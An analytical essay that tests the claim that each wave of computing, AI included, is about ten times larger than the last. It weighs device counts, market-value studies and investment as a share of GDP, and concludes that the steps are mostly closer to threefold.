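# Will each wave of AI be ten times larger than the last? The claim and the evidence

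## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Histories of computing usually divide it into waves, periods in which one new technology or platform draws most new investment and most new users. Mainframes came first, then minicomputers, personal computers, the internet, smartphones and, since about 2022, artificial intelligence. Many investors and technology executives claim that each wave is roughly ten times larger than the one before. If so, the AI wave should end up about ten times larger than the smartphone wave.

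The claim is that the wave ratio, defined as the size of one wave divided by the size of the previous one, stays near ten. "Size" can mean devices, users, yearly spending, company sales or stock-market value. People who repeat the claim rarely give a unit, and they often switch from one measure to another.

### Who makes the claim

Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, developed its version of the claim over several years. Its 2024 essay *Generative AI's Act o1* called the move to cloud software a $350 billion opportunity and put AI's market in the trillions. The firm reasoned that cloud companies sold software per user, while AI companies sell finished work, such as a resolved customer complaint, so their market is everything that businesses pay for services. At the firm's conference in May 2025, its partners said AI's starting market was at least ten times as large as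 the software market at the start of the cloud era, according to the notes in ProductGeeks' *Nature doesn't like vacuum*.

The ten trillion dollar figure appeared that August in the title of Sequoia Capital's *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution*. Sequoia partner Konstantine Buhler does not define the figure in the text, which is mostly about speed. He counts 67 years from the first steam engine to the first factory system, and 17 years from the first graphics chip to the first "AI factory". That is a ratio of about four, but between durations rather than sizes. A year later, in Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution*, Buhler predicted that the AI revolution would be "bigger and much faster" than the Industrial Revolution, and suggested that thinking work makes up about half of a $120 trillion world economy.

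These figures do not agree on a multiple of ten. Julien Bek, also of Sequoia, wrote in *Services* that customers spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. Foundation Capital, another venture firm, sized a similar opportunity at $4.6 trillion, which is thirteen times Sequoia's figure for cloud, and half of the world economy is about 170 times the cloud figure. Customers now spend all of these sums mostly on human work. An AI company that does a $100 job for $10 turns a $10 trillion market into a $1 trillion one. Buhler replies that cheap thinking will create enormous new demand, much as more efficient steam engines raised Britain's coal consumption in the nineteenth century. That may well happen, but today's wage bill is weak evidence of future demand.

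Sequoia also has a large financial stake in the answer. It first backed OpenAI in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026), and it was one of four lead investors in the $65 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May. Bek told Fortune (2026) that the essay on services was meant to highlight one of the firm's investing theses and some startups it had recently backed.

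Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, told CNBC on 1 June 2026 that AI was "more than 10x, probably 50x bigger than dot-com", as quoted in the Miami Herald. He did not say in that remark what "bigger" measured. The day before, SoftBank had announced a €75 billion plan for AI data centres in France. Later that month, Son asked shareholders for another 10 to 15 years, according to *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

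By October SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). Its borrowing includes a $10 billion loan tied to the value of OpenAI's shares, and a large fall in that value can trigger demands for collateral or early repayment. These facts don't make Son wrong, but they are a reason to ask what is being multiplied by fifty.

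Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which builds and sells the Gemini models, uses an older event for comparison, the industrial revolution. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him describing artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical system with the full range of human mental abilities, as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". Ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundredfold increase in the rate of change, so the multiple depends on whether one measures the amount of change or its rate.

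### Three claims under one slogan

At least three claims go by the same slogan. The device claim is that each computing era has ten times as many devices or users as the one before. People usually support it with a Morgan Stanley chart that the investment firm BOND reprinted in 2025. The money claim is that each boom draws in or creates ten times as many dollars as the last. Sequoia's argument is of this kind, and Son's probably is too. The growth claim is that the leading company or model grows tenfold every year or two. The best-known example is the AI developer Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

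Any of these can be true while the others are false. If one wave sells 100 million machines at $2,000 each and the next sells a billion at $200, the number of devices rises tenfold but sales stay at $200 billion. The reverse is also possible. AI could plausibly absorb ten times the investment of the mobile internet without adding any devices, because people reach chatbots through phones and laptops they already own.

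The growth claim is even looser, because a company can grow tenfold in a wave that turns out to be small. If its sales rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, it adds at most $9 billion to its industry's sales, and less if it took customers from rivals.

### The arithmetic of a tenfold step

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. If a tenfold increase takes *n* years, the yearly growth rate is 10^(1/*n*) − 1, and the doubling time is about 0.3 × *n* years.

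| Time for one tenfold step | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 900% | 3.6 months | 10 billion times |
| 2 years | 216% | 7.2 months | 100,000 times |
| 10 years | 26% | 3 years | 10 times |
| 15 years | 17% | 4.5 years | 4.6 times |

If waves arrive ten to fifteen years apart, the money claim requires growth of 17 to 26 percent a year, which is fast but which an industry can sustain for a decade. The growth claim requires at least 216 percent a year, which no company can sustain for long. At that rate, a company with $1 billion in sales would reach $100 trillion in ten years, most of the world economy. One year of very fast growth at one company is therefore poor evidence of how much larger each wave will be than the last.

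Real products run out of new customers, so their growth tends to follow an S-curve, which starts out close to exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. For example, suppose a device has 1 million units in service and a ceiling of 100 million, and grows each year by 100 percent multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unfilled. The count then runs 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.7, 14.9, 27.5, 47.4, 72.4, 92.4 and 99.4 million. Pure doubling gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 million. After three years the two counts differ by less than 4 percent, which could easily be within the error of a market survey. After nine years a forecast that assumed doubling is about five times the actual count.

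A second device now starts in year ten, with 10 million units and a ceiling of 1 billion, and a third starts in year twenty, with 100 million units and a ceiling of 10 billion. These are stacked S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens. The total at the end of each decade is about 100 million, then 1.1 billion, then 11.1 billion. On a logarithmic chart, where every factor of ten takes up the same height, the total climbs in steps around a straight line of roughly 26 percent growth a year, although no single device grew steadily at that pace. The trend continues only if new devices keep arriving on schedule, each with a ceiling ten times higher than the last. If no fourth device comes, the total stops at 11.1 billion, and a forecaster could not have predicted this from the first thirty years of totals alone.

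This is the serious form of the tenfold claim. A proponent can concede that every technology saturates and still expect the series to continue. The weak point is that the proponent then needs a reason to expect another curve with a higher ceiling.

### Choices that create or erase a factor of ten

Even with accurate data, the ratio between two booms can vary widely depending on whether an analyst compares peak years or cumulative totals. For example, a short boom might have spending of $50 billion, $100 billion and $50 billion in three successive years, while a later one might average $200 billion a year for ten years and peak at $300 billion. The later boom is three times larger by peak year and ten times larger by cumulative total ($2 trillion against $200 billion).

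Inflation and economic growth matter as much. If GDP, an economy's total annual output, grows 5 percent a year in current dollars, it more than triples in 25 years. A boom ten times larger in dollars than one 25 years earlier is then only about three times larger as a share of GDP. Dollars are the right unit for an investor who wants to know how much money a market may return, but share of GDP is a better measure of how heavily a boom weighs on an economy.

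Another mistake is to compare a forecast for AI with actual results for earlier technologies. Maruccia reports in *SoftBank boss says the AI revolution will cost $5 trillion a year* that in July 2026 Son predicted AI spending of $5 trillion a year through 2040, on the assumption that AI revenue might reach 20 percent of world GDP by then. At the world economy's current size, that share would be about $24 trillion a year. Dividing that figure by the internet's actual revenue in 2000 gives a huge ratio, but a like-for-like comparison would use the revenue that enthusiasts in 2000 expected from the internet.

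The result also depends on how the waves are divided. Fundrise, an investment firm, compared waves by market value and found that each was roughly three times as large as the last. It put the internet at $646 billion, about 3.5 times the PC wave; mobile at $2.16 trillion, 3.4 times the internet; and cloud at a projected $6.5 trillion, 3 times mobile. But Fortune (2018), in a profile of Simon Segars, then chief executive of the chip designer Arm, treated smartphones and cloud as a single era. If mobile and cloud are merged in Fundrise's figures, the combined wave is ten times as large as the internet wave using the cloud figure alone, or thirteen times using the sum.

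The tenfold rule's prediction depends on how the waves are counted. Segars counted AI-powered devices as the fifth era of computing. Forrester's *The Seventh Wave* puts AI seventh, with social media, mobile and cloud as separate waves. AI comes three steps after the PC in Segars's count and five in Forrester's, so the rule predicts that AI will be either 1,000 or 100,000 times the size of the PC wave. The growth per wave implied by Son's figure of fifty also depends on the count. If only the smartphone wave came between the dot-com boom and AI, each of the two steps is about sevenfold, and a tenfold rule would have required a total of a hundred. If cloud was a further wave, each of the three steps is less than fourfold, and the rule would have required a thousand.

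### Is AI a new wave at all?

The economist Carlota Perez, who studies surges of technological change that last about half a century, poses the hardest version of the boundary problem. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely connected innovations that can upend the whole economy, generally with a new infrastructure and a cheap input that is useful everywhere. She counts five: the industrial revolution from the 1770s; steam and railways from the 1830s; steel, electricity and heavy engineering from the 1870s; oil, cars and mass production from the 1910s; and information and communications technology from the 1970s.

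She does not consider AI a sixth revolution. It depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so she places it within the digital revolution, perhaps as a third leap after those two. Her closest parallel is plastics. Synthetic materials began to enter every industry in the 1930s, displacing many skills and damaging the economies of countries that exported natural materials, but they were still part of the age of mass production. She grants that electricity "certainly looked like a revolution", but it needed cheap steel.

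Dependence on older technology does not by itself show that AI belongs to the current revolution, because each of Perez's revolutions built on the one before. In her account, some technologies blend into the current revolution, as plastics did, and others are forerunners of the next, as Bessemer steel was in the 1860s and early computers were in the 1950s. AI might prepare a sixth revolution centred on biotechnology or new materials. But observers can tell a forerunner from a late arrival only decades afterwards. Buhler's dating has changed. The 2025 text starts the cognitive revolution with the graphics chip of 1999, while the 2026 essay treats neural networks as the next wave in a revolution that began with electronic computing, which is close to Perez's position.

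Applying the tenfold claim to Perez's surges depends on whether AI starts a new surge or is a late phase of the digital one. If AI starts a new surge, it should be compared with the whole digital era since the 1970s, including PCs, the internet and smartphones. Her surges start 40 to 60 years apart, and a tenfold increase over 50 years is growth of only 4.7 percent a year, slower than American GDP in current dollars has grown since the 1970s. A claim that spending grows tenfold on that timescale would therefore mean almost nothing. If AI is a late phase of the digital surge, spending on it belongs in the same total as spending on smartphones, and there is no ratio between surges to calculate. The shorter waves defined at the start of this section avoid this problem by setting Perez's question aside, since AI now draws much of the new investment in computing whichever surge it belongs to.

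A fair test applies one measure, chosen in advance, to every wave. The tester also has to commit to a list of waves with start and end dates and, because AI's wave is unfinished, compare them at the same stage, such as the peak year or the fifth year. Six waves yield only five ratios, so one doubtful boundary can change the result. The tester must then decide what range counts as "about ten". If ratios are rounded to the nearest order of magnitude, anything from 3.2 to 32 counts as ten, so Fundrise's ratios of 3.5 and 3.4 would pass as tenfold steps while its ratio of 3 would fail. A range of five to twenty would be stricter, provided that the tester chooses it before calculating the ratios.

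## Counts of devices, users and market value across computing eras

The device claim is older than the AI boom and began as an idea about prices. Gordon Bell, who designed minicomputers and later worked at Microsoft Research, wrote *Effect of Technology on Near Term Computer Structures* with Chen and Rege in 1972. The paper argued that better components did more than design techniques or users' wishes to determine which computers would come next. Later writers usually cite it as the first statement of Bell's law, which holds that a new, cheaper class of computer appears about once a decade and creates a new industry.

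### Bell's law and the market for cheaper machines

*Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes* (Bell, 2007) defines a class as a set of computers in one price range that share a programming environment, a network and a way of interacting with users. Mainframes, minicomputers, personal computers and mobile phones are each a class.

Bell estimates that chipmakers fit about a hundred times as many components into the same area every ten years. Makers of an established class of computer usually use that gain to sell a much faster machine at the old price, because their customers want the extra power. But a newcomer can build the smallest machine that still does what last decade's machine did, and charge far less for it. That brings in customers who could never afford the older class. Higher volume then lowers costs again, by 10 to 15 percent for each doubling of the total number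 built. At that rate, a tenfold increase in production cuts costs by only 30 to 42 percent, so most of the fall in price has to come from better chips.

Prices fell sharply between the early classes of computer. The first commercial mainframe, the UNIVAC 1 of 1951, cost $1 million or more. The PDP-8, which Bell calls the first minicomputer, cost $18,000 in 1965, less than a fiftieth as much. Cheaper classes of computer also improve until they can do the work of more expensive ones. Machines built from several microprocessors displaced traditional minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995.

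Bell did not claim that each class is ten times larger than the last. The published version of the article, *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008), has one phrase about growth, that a class "approximately doubles each decade", and Bell does not explain what doubles. The article also gives a rough guide to how sales vary with price. Bell expected that in 2010 buyers would take tens of computers costing around $100 million each, and billions of phones and similar devices costing under $100. From the first group to the second, the price falls by a factor of a million and the number sold rises by a factor of about a hundred million. On average, a tenfold cut in price goes with about twenty times as many units but only about twice the revenue. These are very round numbers, but they suggest how the number of devices could grow tenfold with each class while market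 value grows far less.

AI may not fit this mechanism. Bell expected the next class to be dust-sized wireless sensors, tens of billions of them and eventually perhaps trillions. Today's large AI models run at the opposite end of the price range, on huge clusters of processors, which Bell described as limited in size only by customers' budgets. A defender of the claim could reasonably extend Bell's argument by saying that the new class is a service rather than a machine, and that AI companies now sell cheaply a kind of work that used to be expensive. The wave would then have to be measured by users or completed tasks instead of devices.

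### How the tenfold rule appeared

The tenfold figure came from a chart that Mary Meeker, who led technology research at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, presented at a San Francisco conference in October 2009. The chart was titled "New Computing Cycles Supported by 10x More Devices". *Economy + Internet Trends* (Meeker, Devitt and Wu, 2009) put mainframes at more than 1 million units, minicomputers at 10 million, PCs at 100 million, and cellphones and desktop internet users at 1 billion. For the mobile wave, then just beginning, it gave "10B+ Units???".

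Two months later, the bank's analysts had turned the chart into a rule. In the wording that Cecala reproduces, they described a "10x user multiplier effect", by which the number of users or units increases tenfold from cycle to cycle. On market value, Morgan Stanley's *The Mobile Internet Report* (2009) said only that the winners of each cycle "often" create more than the winners of the last, and gave no multiple. The analysts' data could hardly have supported one, because their October slides ranked the winners of the 1950s to the 1980s by revenue and those of the internet era by gains in stock-market value.

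The same team's more detailed forecasts were much lower than ten billion. Benton's *Mobile data set to explode* reports that the team expected the mobile internet to have at least twice as many subscribers as the desktop internet. The October slides include a forecast of 2.8 billion subscriptions to 3G and faster networks in 2014. Both forecasts are consistent with ten billion devices only if the average subscriber owns several.

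Even the regular spacing of the cycles depended on changing some dates. In October, Meeker's team placed mainframes in the 1950s, minicomputers in the 1960s and PCs in the 1980s, which left the 1970s without a wave. The December presentation, as reported in *Morgan Stanley drinks the Apple Kool-Aid* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009), moved mainframes to the 1960s and minicomputers to the 1970s, so that every decade had one.

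Meeker then took the chart to two venture capital firms. A slide in KPCB's *Internet Trends 2014* (2014), which Meeker prepared at Kleiner Perkins Caufield Byers, repeats the tenfold rule and cites the 2009 report as its source. Global Nerdy's *Infographic* (2014) redrew the chart and concluded that the pattern would probably hold, which would give mobile ten billion units or users. The chart reappeared in 2025 in a report from BOND, a firm Meeker co-founded, as *AI Market Trends in Charts and Graphs* notes. BOND credits this version to a 2023 Morgan Stanley study. Meeker was behind the 2009, 2014 and 2025 publications, so they are not three independent findings of the rule. Meeker's employers also had a commercial interest in the subject. Morgan Stanley disclosed in 2009 that it did investment banking for companies it covered, and Kleiner Perkins and BOND invest in technology startups.

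### The 2025 counts

*Trends* (Meeker, Simons and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for each of six eras. The last column shows each figure divided by the previous era's.

| Era | Number | What the number covers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | 1 million | Units, no date given | |
| Minicomputer | 10 million | Units, no date given | 10 |
| PC | 300 million | Units in 2000 | 30 |
| Desktop internet | 1 billion | Users in 2005, installed base in 2010 | 3.3 |
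| Mobile internet | 4 billion | Smartphones and tablets in use in 2020 | 4 |
| AI | Tens of billions | Devices and users that could end up using AI | Not a count |

The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 8. This supports a tenfold rule less than it appears to, because the intermediate figures cancel out and the mean depends only on the first and last counts, 1 million mainframes and 4 billion mobile devices. If there were really 100,000 mainframes, the mean would be 14, and if there were 4 million, it would be under 6.

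The early figures are hard to check because BOND gives no date or method for them. Bell and Strecker (1975) reported in *Computer Structures* that DEC had built about 20,000 PDP-11 minicomputers in six years, which allows a partial check of the minicomputer figure. Bell later counted 92 companies that formed to make minicomputers. If every one of them had matched the PDP-11's figure, the total would have been about 1.8 million. Minicomputers kept selling into the 1980s, so BOND's figure of ten million is not impossible, but it needs better evidence.

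The average also combines early and late ratios that differ widely, with the first two averaging 17 and the last two 3.7. Part of that difference comes from the choice of dates. In 2009 Meeker's team used the 1993 PC count of 100 million, which gave a tenfold increase both before and after the PC. The 2025 chart uses the PC count for 2000, which changes those two ratios to 30 and 3.3. Neither date is wrong, and the combined increase from minicomputers to the desktop internet is a hundredfold either way. But choosing a different year for an era can move a factor of three between adjacent ratios.

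BOND also changes the unit it counts, from machines in the PC era to people in the desktop internet era (at least for 2005) and back to machines in the mobile era. A family of four that shared one PC in 2005 could appear as one PC and four internet users, a fourfold increase without any new hardware. If each of the four later had a phone and a tablet, the count would double to eight without any new people.

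Whether these ratios confirm the rule depends on how strictly one reads "about ten". All four fall within the loose range of 3.2 to 32, although 3.3 and 30 only just qualify. The stricter range of five to twenty includes only the step from mainframes to minicomputers, which has the weakest data. Four ratios are also too few for a statistical test to settle much. A firmer finding is that the number of devices grew thirteenfold, or roughly one factor of ten, over two waves, from 300 million PCs in 2000 to 4 billion mobile devices in 2020.

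### What happened to the ten billion mobile devices

The mobile wave is the best test of the rule because Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast its size in advance. Their chart, which ran to 2020, showed more than ten billion units. BOND's figure for 2020 is about four billion, or 40 percent of the forecast.

The two figures cover different devices. BOND's figure covers only smartphones and tablets, while the 2009 chart also included ordinary cellphones, music players, e-readers, game devices, home entertainment, wireless home appliances and car electronics such as satellite navigation and anti-lock brakes. The Register's *Mobile internet to eat world, apparently* likewise described the December forecast as covering everything from smartphones to games consoles and netbooks.

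On the broad definition, the forecast may well have come true. The October slides put the number of devices with Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, at more than two billion when shipments were growing 45 percent a year. Growth of about 14 percent a year from there would have reached ten billion by 2020.

But nobody applied the broad definition to the earlier waves. If the computer in a car's brakes counts as a mobile device, then similar chips in the cars and appliances of the 1990s and 2000s should count towards the desktop internet era. Bell reports that production of chips based on Arm designs, most of them hidden inside other products, reached two billion a year in 2006, twice the one billion internet users that Morgan Stanley used to represent the whole era. Applying the broad definition consistently would therefore raise the mobile wave's starting figure as well as its result. The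 ratio could then easily be well below ten, and it is about four if the narrow definition is used consistently instead.

The narrow count also showed signs of saturation. According to *Mary Meeker's Internet Trends Report* (Meyer, 2018), smartphone shipments did not grow in 2017, and growth in the number of internet users had slowed from 12 to 7 percent a year. Meeker (2019) reported in *Internet Trends* that shipments fell in 2018, and observed that new growth is harder to find once more than half the world is online. Smartphones had followed an S-curve that was levelling off far below ten billion.

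The technology analyst Benedict Evans's argument in *Mobile leverage* supports the tenfold figure better than the device counts do. He argued that smartphones enlarge the internet five or ten times, when a plain count of devices would suggest only two or three, because phones differ in kind from PCs. Many PC owners got by on a few memorised procedures, while far fewer people find a phone hard to use. This seems right as a description of what happened, since a phone with a camera and a map is useful in places where a desktop computer is not. But Evans's multiple is a judgement about usefulness, and an analyst who multiplies devices by usefulness for the mobile wave has to do the same for earlier waves, since the PC was also much easier to use than the minicomputer.

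### The AI entry

Unlike BOND's other five figures, its "tens of billions" for AI is a potential total, not a count of existing AI devices. According to its footnote, the figure covers devices and users that could end up with AI, including smartphones, robots and the internet of things (everyday objects with network connections). It also includes the phones that make up most of the mobile entry, so much of the AI wave would be the previous wave's hardware running new software.

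If "tens of billions" means 40 billion devices, that is four times the ten billion Morgan Stanley thought possible for mobile in 2009, and a tenfold step would need 100 billion. Dividing 40 billion by the 4 billion phones and tablets does give the expected factor of ten, but it compares a broadly defined estimate of potential with a narrowly defined count of actual devices. Morgan Stanley's figure is the proper comparison because it is also an estimate of potential and uses a similarly broad definition.

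Actual use is much lower. BOND reports 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025, a fifth of its figure of four billion for mobile. That was early in the wave, and the number has grown since, but a count of people cannot rise tenfold from four billion when the world has about eight billion people. Only a count of machines could continue the series. It may eventually make sense to count software agents or robots if billions of them come into use, although an agent that runs for ten seconds on a shared server is not very comparable to a mainframe.

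### Market value and the "Rule of 3"

Fundrise's analysis, which found threefold steps in market value, tests the money claim. The firm's analysts collected the yearly market capitalisation (share price times number of shares) of more than 250 technology companies from the 1980s to 2024, mostly public companies worth at least $1 billion. Large companies take part in several waves, so the analysts divided each company's market value among waves in proportion to the revenue of its business segments. For example, if Microsoft earned 40 percent of its revenue from cloud services, 40 percent of its market value would go to the cloud wave. They then added up the market value assigned to each wave.

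Market value grew by an average factor of 3.3 from one wave to the next, or 3.4 without the projected figure for cloud, and Fundrise calls this the "Rule of 3". It rose about twelvefold in two steps, from $186 billion for the PC wave at its peak to $2.16 trillion for mobile, close to the thirteenfold rise in BOND's device counts between the same two eras. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two studies use different measures and dates. Still, in both studies the tenfold increase takes two waves rather than one.

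Fundrise finds a factor of ten in the hardware. It associates the PC era with chips of tens of millions of transistors, the internet with hundreds of millions, mobile with billions, cloud with tens of billions and AI with hundreds of billions. It theorizes that each tenfold gain in computing power makes possible a new wave worth about three times as much as the last. The timing fits poorly with Bell's decade. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, as Fundrise assumes, a tenfold gain takes less than seven years, and a decade brings a 32-fold gain.

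Fundrise's method divides a company's market value among its businesses by revenue, which wrongly treats every dollar of sales as equally valuable to shareholders. If a company is worth $1 trillion and its cloud business brings in 20 percent of revenue but half of the profit, the method assigns $200 billion to cloud, while dividing by profit would assign $500 billion. A fast-growing new business is also likely to be worth more per dollar of sales than a mature one, so the method probably undervalues each wave when it is young and overvalues the older business in the same company.

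The $1 billion threshold probably pushes the ratios up. A billion dollars was a much higher bar for a computer company in the 1980s than it is today, so the sample probably misses more of the PC wave than of the cloud wave. The choice of year is also a problem. Fundrise concedes that market values in any given year may not fit the rule, because of episodes such as the dot-com bubble, but argues that they later return to the trend. That may be true, but an analyst who can exclude the years that don't fit has a good chance of finding a regular pattern in the rest.

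All the figures are in current dollars, and share prices rise over time in most industries. Fundrise values cloud at about $6 trillion, or 11 percent of a US stock market worth $55 trillion. It expects AI to reach about $21 trillion in the early 2030s, or 21 percent of a market that might be worth $100 trillion by then. AI would be more than three times as large as cloud in dollars, but about twice as large as a share of the market.

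The $21 trillion figure extends the pattern, and Fundrise's evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Fundrise assumes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and then worth nearly $3 trillion, holds 75 percent of the value of AI hardware. It concludes that AI hardware is worth $5.3 trillion, but $3 trillion divided by 0.75 is $4 trillion. Fundrise then assumes that hardware makes up a quarter of the AI wave's value, which gives $21 trillion from its own figure and $16 trillion from the corrected one. The quarter is an average of shares that range from 51 percent in the PC wave to 11 percent in cloud. With $4 trillion of hardware, those two shares imply a total of $8 trillion or $36 trillion, so almost any projection would have passed this check.

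Fundrise also suggests that AI might exceed the rule. It argues that if computing power grows twentyfold in the time it used to grow tenfold, market value might rise sixfold instead of threefold. This does not follow from its own pattern. If each tenfold increase in computing power triples market value, a twentyfold increase multiplies it by about 4.2.

Fundrise sells shares in a technology fund, and the study ends with the fund's disclaimer. That is a reason to be wary of the $21 trillion figure. It is little reason to doubt the finding that the steps were smaller than tenfold, since a seller of technology investments gains nothing from a low ratio. If the AI wave were ten times the $6.5 trillion the study projects for cloud, it would be worth $65 trillion, more than the entire US stock market at the time of the study.

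## Investment booms measured against the size of the economy

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as track, cable and data centres. It is a more solid measure of a boom than share prices, which can double without anyone building anything, and analysts can compare it across two centuries by dividing it by GDP. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of finance and real estate at Columbia Business School, did this in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September 2026. He projected that from 2025 to 2032 AI data centres would take a larger share of American GDP than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications did during their own booms.

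### The projected cost of AI data centres

Van Nieuwerburgh starts with the cost of one AI campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 American homes. The buildings cost about $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. That comes to $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at that price. By then they would also have spent about $2.8 trillion on another 118 gigawatts due to open later. The total is $10.3 trillion over eight years, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year.

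The country now has about 57 gigawatts of data centres, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, so the projection would roughly quadruple that capacity. CNA calls the 183 gigawatts a conservative estimate, but developers can cancel projects or fail to get the chips and power. If they built half as much at the same price, AI's average share would be about 1.8 percent of GDP, less than the railroads' share.

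In a March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated 200 gigawatts, $8.2 trillion and 2.8 percent of GDP from announced and planned projects. The total rose by a quarter in six months, mostly because the September version adds spending on projects that will open after 2032.

### Six booms compared

The table gives both drafts' figures for average yearly investment as a share of American GDP. Each ratio divides a boom's share by the previous boom's.

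| Boom | September draft | Ratio | March draft | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 0.66% | | | |
| Railroads | 2.24% | 3.4 | 2.4% | |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.5 |
| Highways | 1.13% | 2.3 | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| Telecommunications | 1.1% | 1.0 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| AI (projected, 2025–2032) | 3.63% | 3.3 | 2.8% | 3.5 |

AI would be the largest boom on the list, with 1.6 times the railroads' share. But no boom was close to ten times the size of the one before. The two biggest increases in the September draft are a little over threefold, just enough to count as "about ten" on the loosest reading, which accepts anything above 3.2. The share also fell twice, with electrification taking less than a quarter of the railroads' share and telecommunications taking slightly less than highways. From canals to AI, the share grows 5.5 times in five steps, an average factor of 1.4 per step.

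Investment as a share of GDP could not grow tenfold with each wave for long. If AI investment reached ten times the telecommunications share, it would be 11 percent of GDP, more than three-fifths of all that American businesses and households now invest in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Another tenfold increase would push the next wave's investment above GDP itself.

The claim about money holds up better in current dollars. American GDP averaged just under $10 trillion a year from 1996 to 2003, the March draft's dates for the telecommunications boom. At 1.1 percent of GDP a year, the boom cost about $860 billion, and the $10.3 trillion projected for AI is twelve times that. Economic growth accounts for a factor of 3.6, and AI's larger share of GDP for a factor of 3.3. AI may therefore absorb ten times as many dollars as the telecommunications boom, but smartphones and cloud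 computing came in between. If even one of them counts as a wave, the twelvefold increase becomes two increases of about 3.5 times each, close to the threefold steps that Fundrise found in market value.

The dollar comparison is less informative over longer periods. According to Henderson's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, railroads cost about $173 billion in today's money. AI's projected total is about 60 times as much. But if $173 billion was 2.24 percent of output over twenty years, the American economy then produced only about $390 billion a year, roughly half of what five technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

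The historical shares are uncertain. Between March and September, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for electrification fell by more than half and his figure for telecommunications rose by more than a third, which reversed their ranking. Official American GDP figures begin in 1929, so shares for canals and railroads depend on historians' reconstructions of the economy. Errors of this size could easily turn a ratio of two into one or four, but they are unlikely to hide a consistent tenfold increase from one boom to the next.

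The ranking is also different when the booms are compared by peak year. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz puts railroad spending at 6.0 percent of GDP in 1870, highways at 2.0 percent in 1964 and telecommunications at 1.2 percent in 2000. To match the railroads' peak, AI spending as a share of GDP would have to be about two-thirds above its projected average in at least one year.

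A boom's share of GDP also doesn't show how much the technology changed the economy. Electrification has the smallest share in the September draft, yet it let manufacturers replace central steam engines and drive belts with separate electric motors and rearrange their factories around them. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* points out that electric utilities earned little of that gain because they sold power at regulated rates. AI could likewise change the economy more or less than spending on its construction suggests.

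### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have done most of the building so far. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses their capital expenditure, collected from company filings and forecasts, as the input to an economic model of productivity booms.

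| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five companies, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Spending was flat in 2023 and then grew fivefold in three years. The 2027 figures are less certain than the rest because none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated them from contracts, leases and revenue targets.

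Results since then have exceeded the 2026 forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the third-quarter figures for every company in the group except Oracle. These four companies spent more than $210 billion in the quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Their guidance for the full year is $720–740 billion, which they would reach by spending about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. Adding the $65 billion forecast for Oracle brings the total to $785–805 billion, consistent with the $801 billion forecast that *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (The Irish Times, 2026) takes from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper.

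Amazon and Google told investors in October that they would spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars unless the industry deliberately slows AI development. Supply can also limit spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

By Van Nieuwerburgh's count, the five companies' capex was $97 billion in 2020, so it will have grown about eightfold by 2026, or 42 percent a year. This is close to tenfold, but it doesn't compare one wave of AI with the last. The spending is also getting harder to pay for, since the 2026 total is 113 percent of the companies' operating cash flow.

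Comparing peak years is fairer because it does not depend on a forecast for 2032. Wachter and Wachter put telecommunications investment at about 1.5 percent of GDP at its peak. AI investment in 2026 is 2.4 percent of GDP, 1.6 times as much, and the companies have already spent most of it.

The projected average of 3.63 percent needs much more. After roughly $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026, investors would have to spend about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, nearly twice the 2026 level. (This is approximate, since the five companies also build abroad and other firms build in the United States.)

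The projection also includes no crash, while the averages for railroads and telecommunications include the years after their crashes. If AI spending followed Wachter and Wachter's figures through 2027 and then dropped to 1.5 percent of GDP for five years, the average for 2025–2032 would be 1.8 percent, half the projection and only 1.6 times the telecommunications average.

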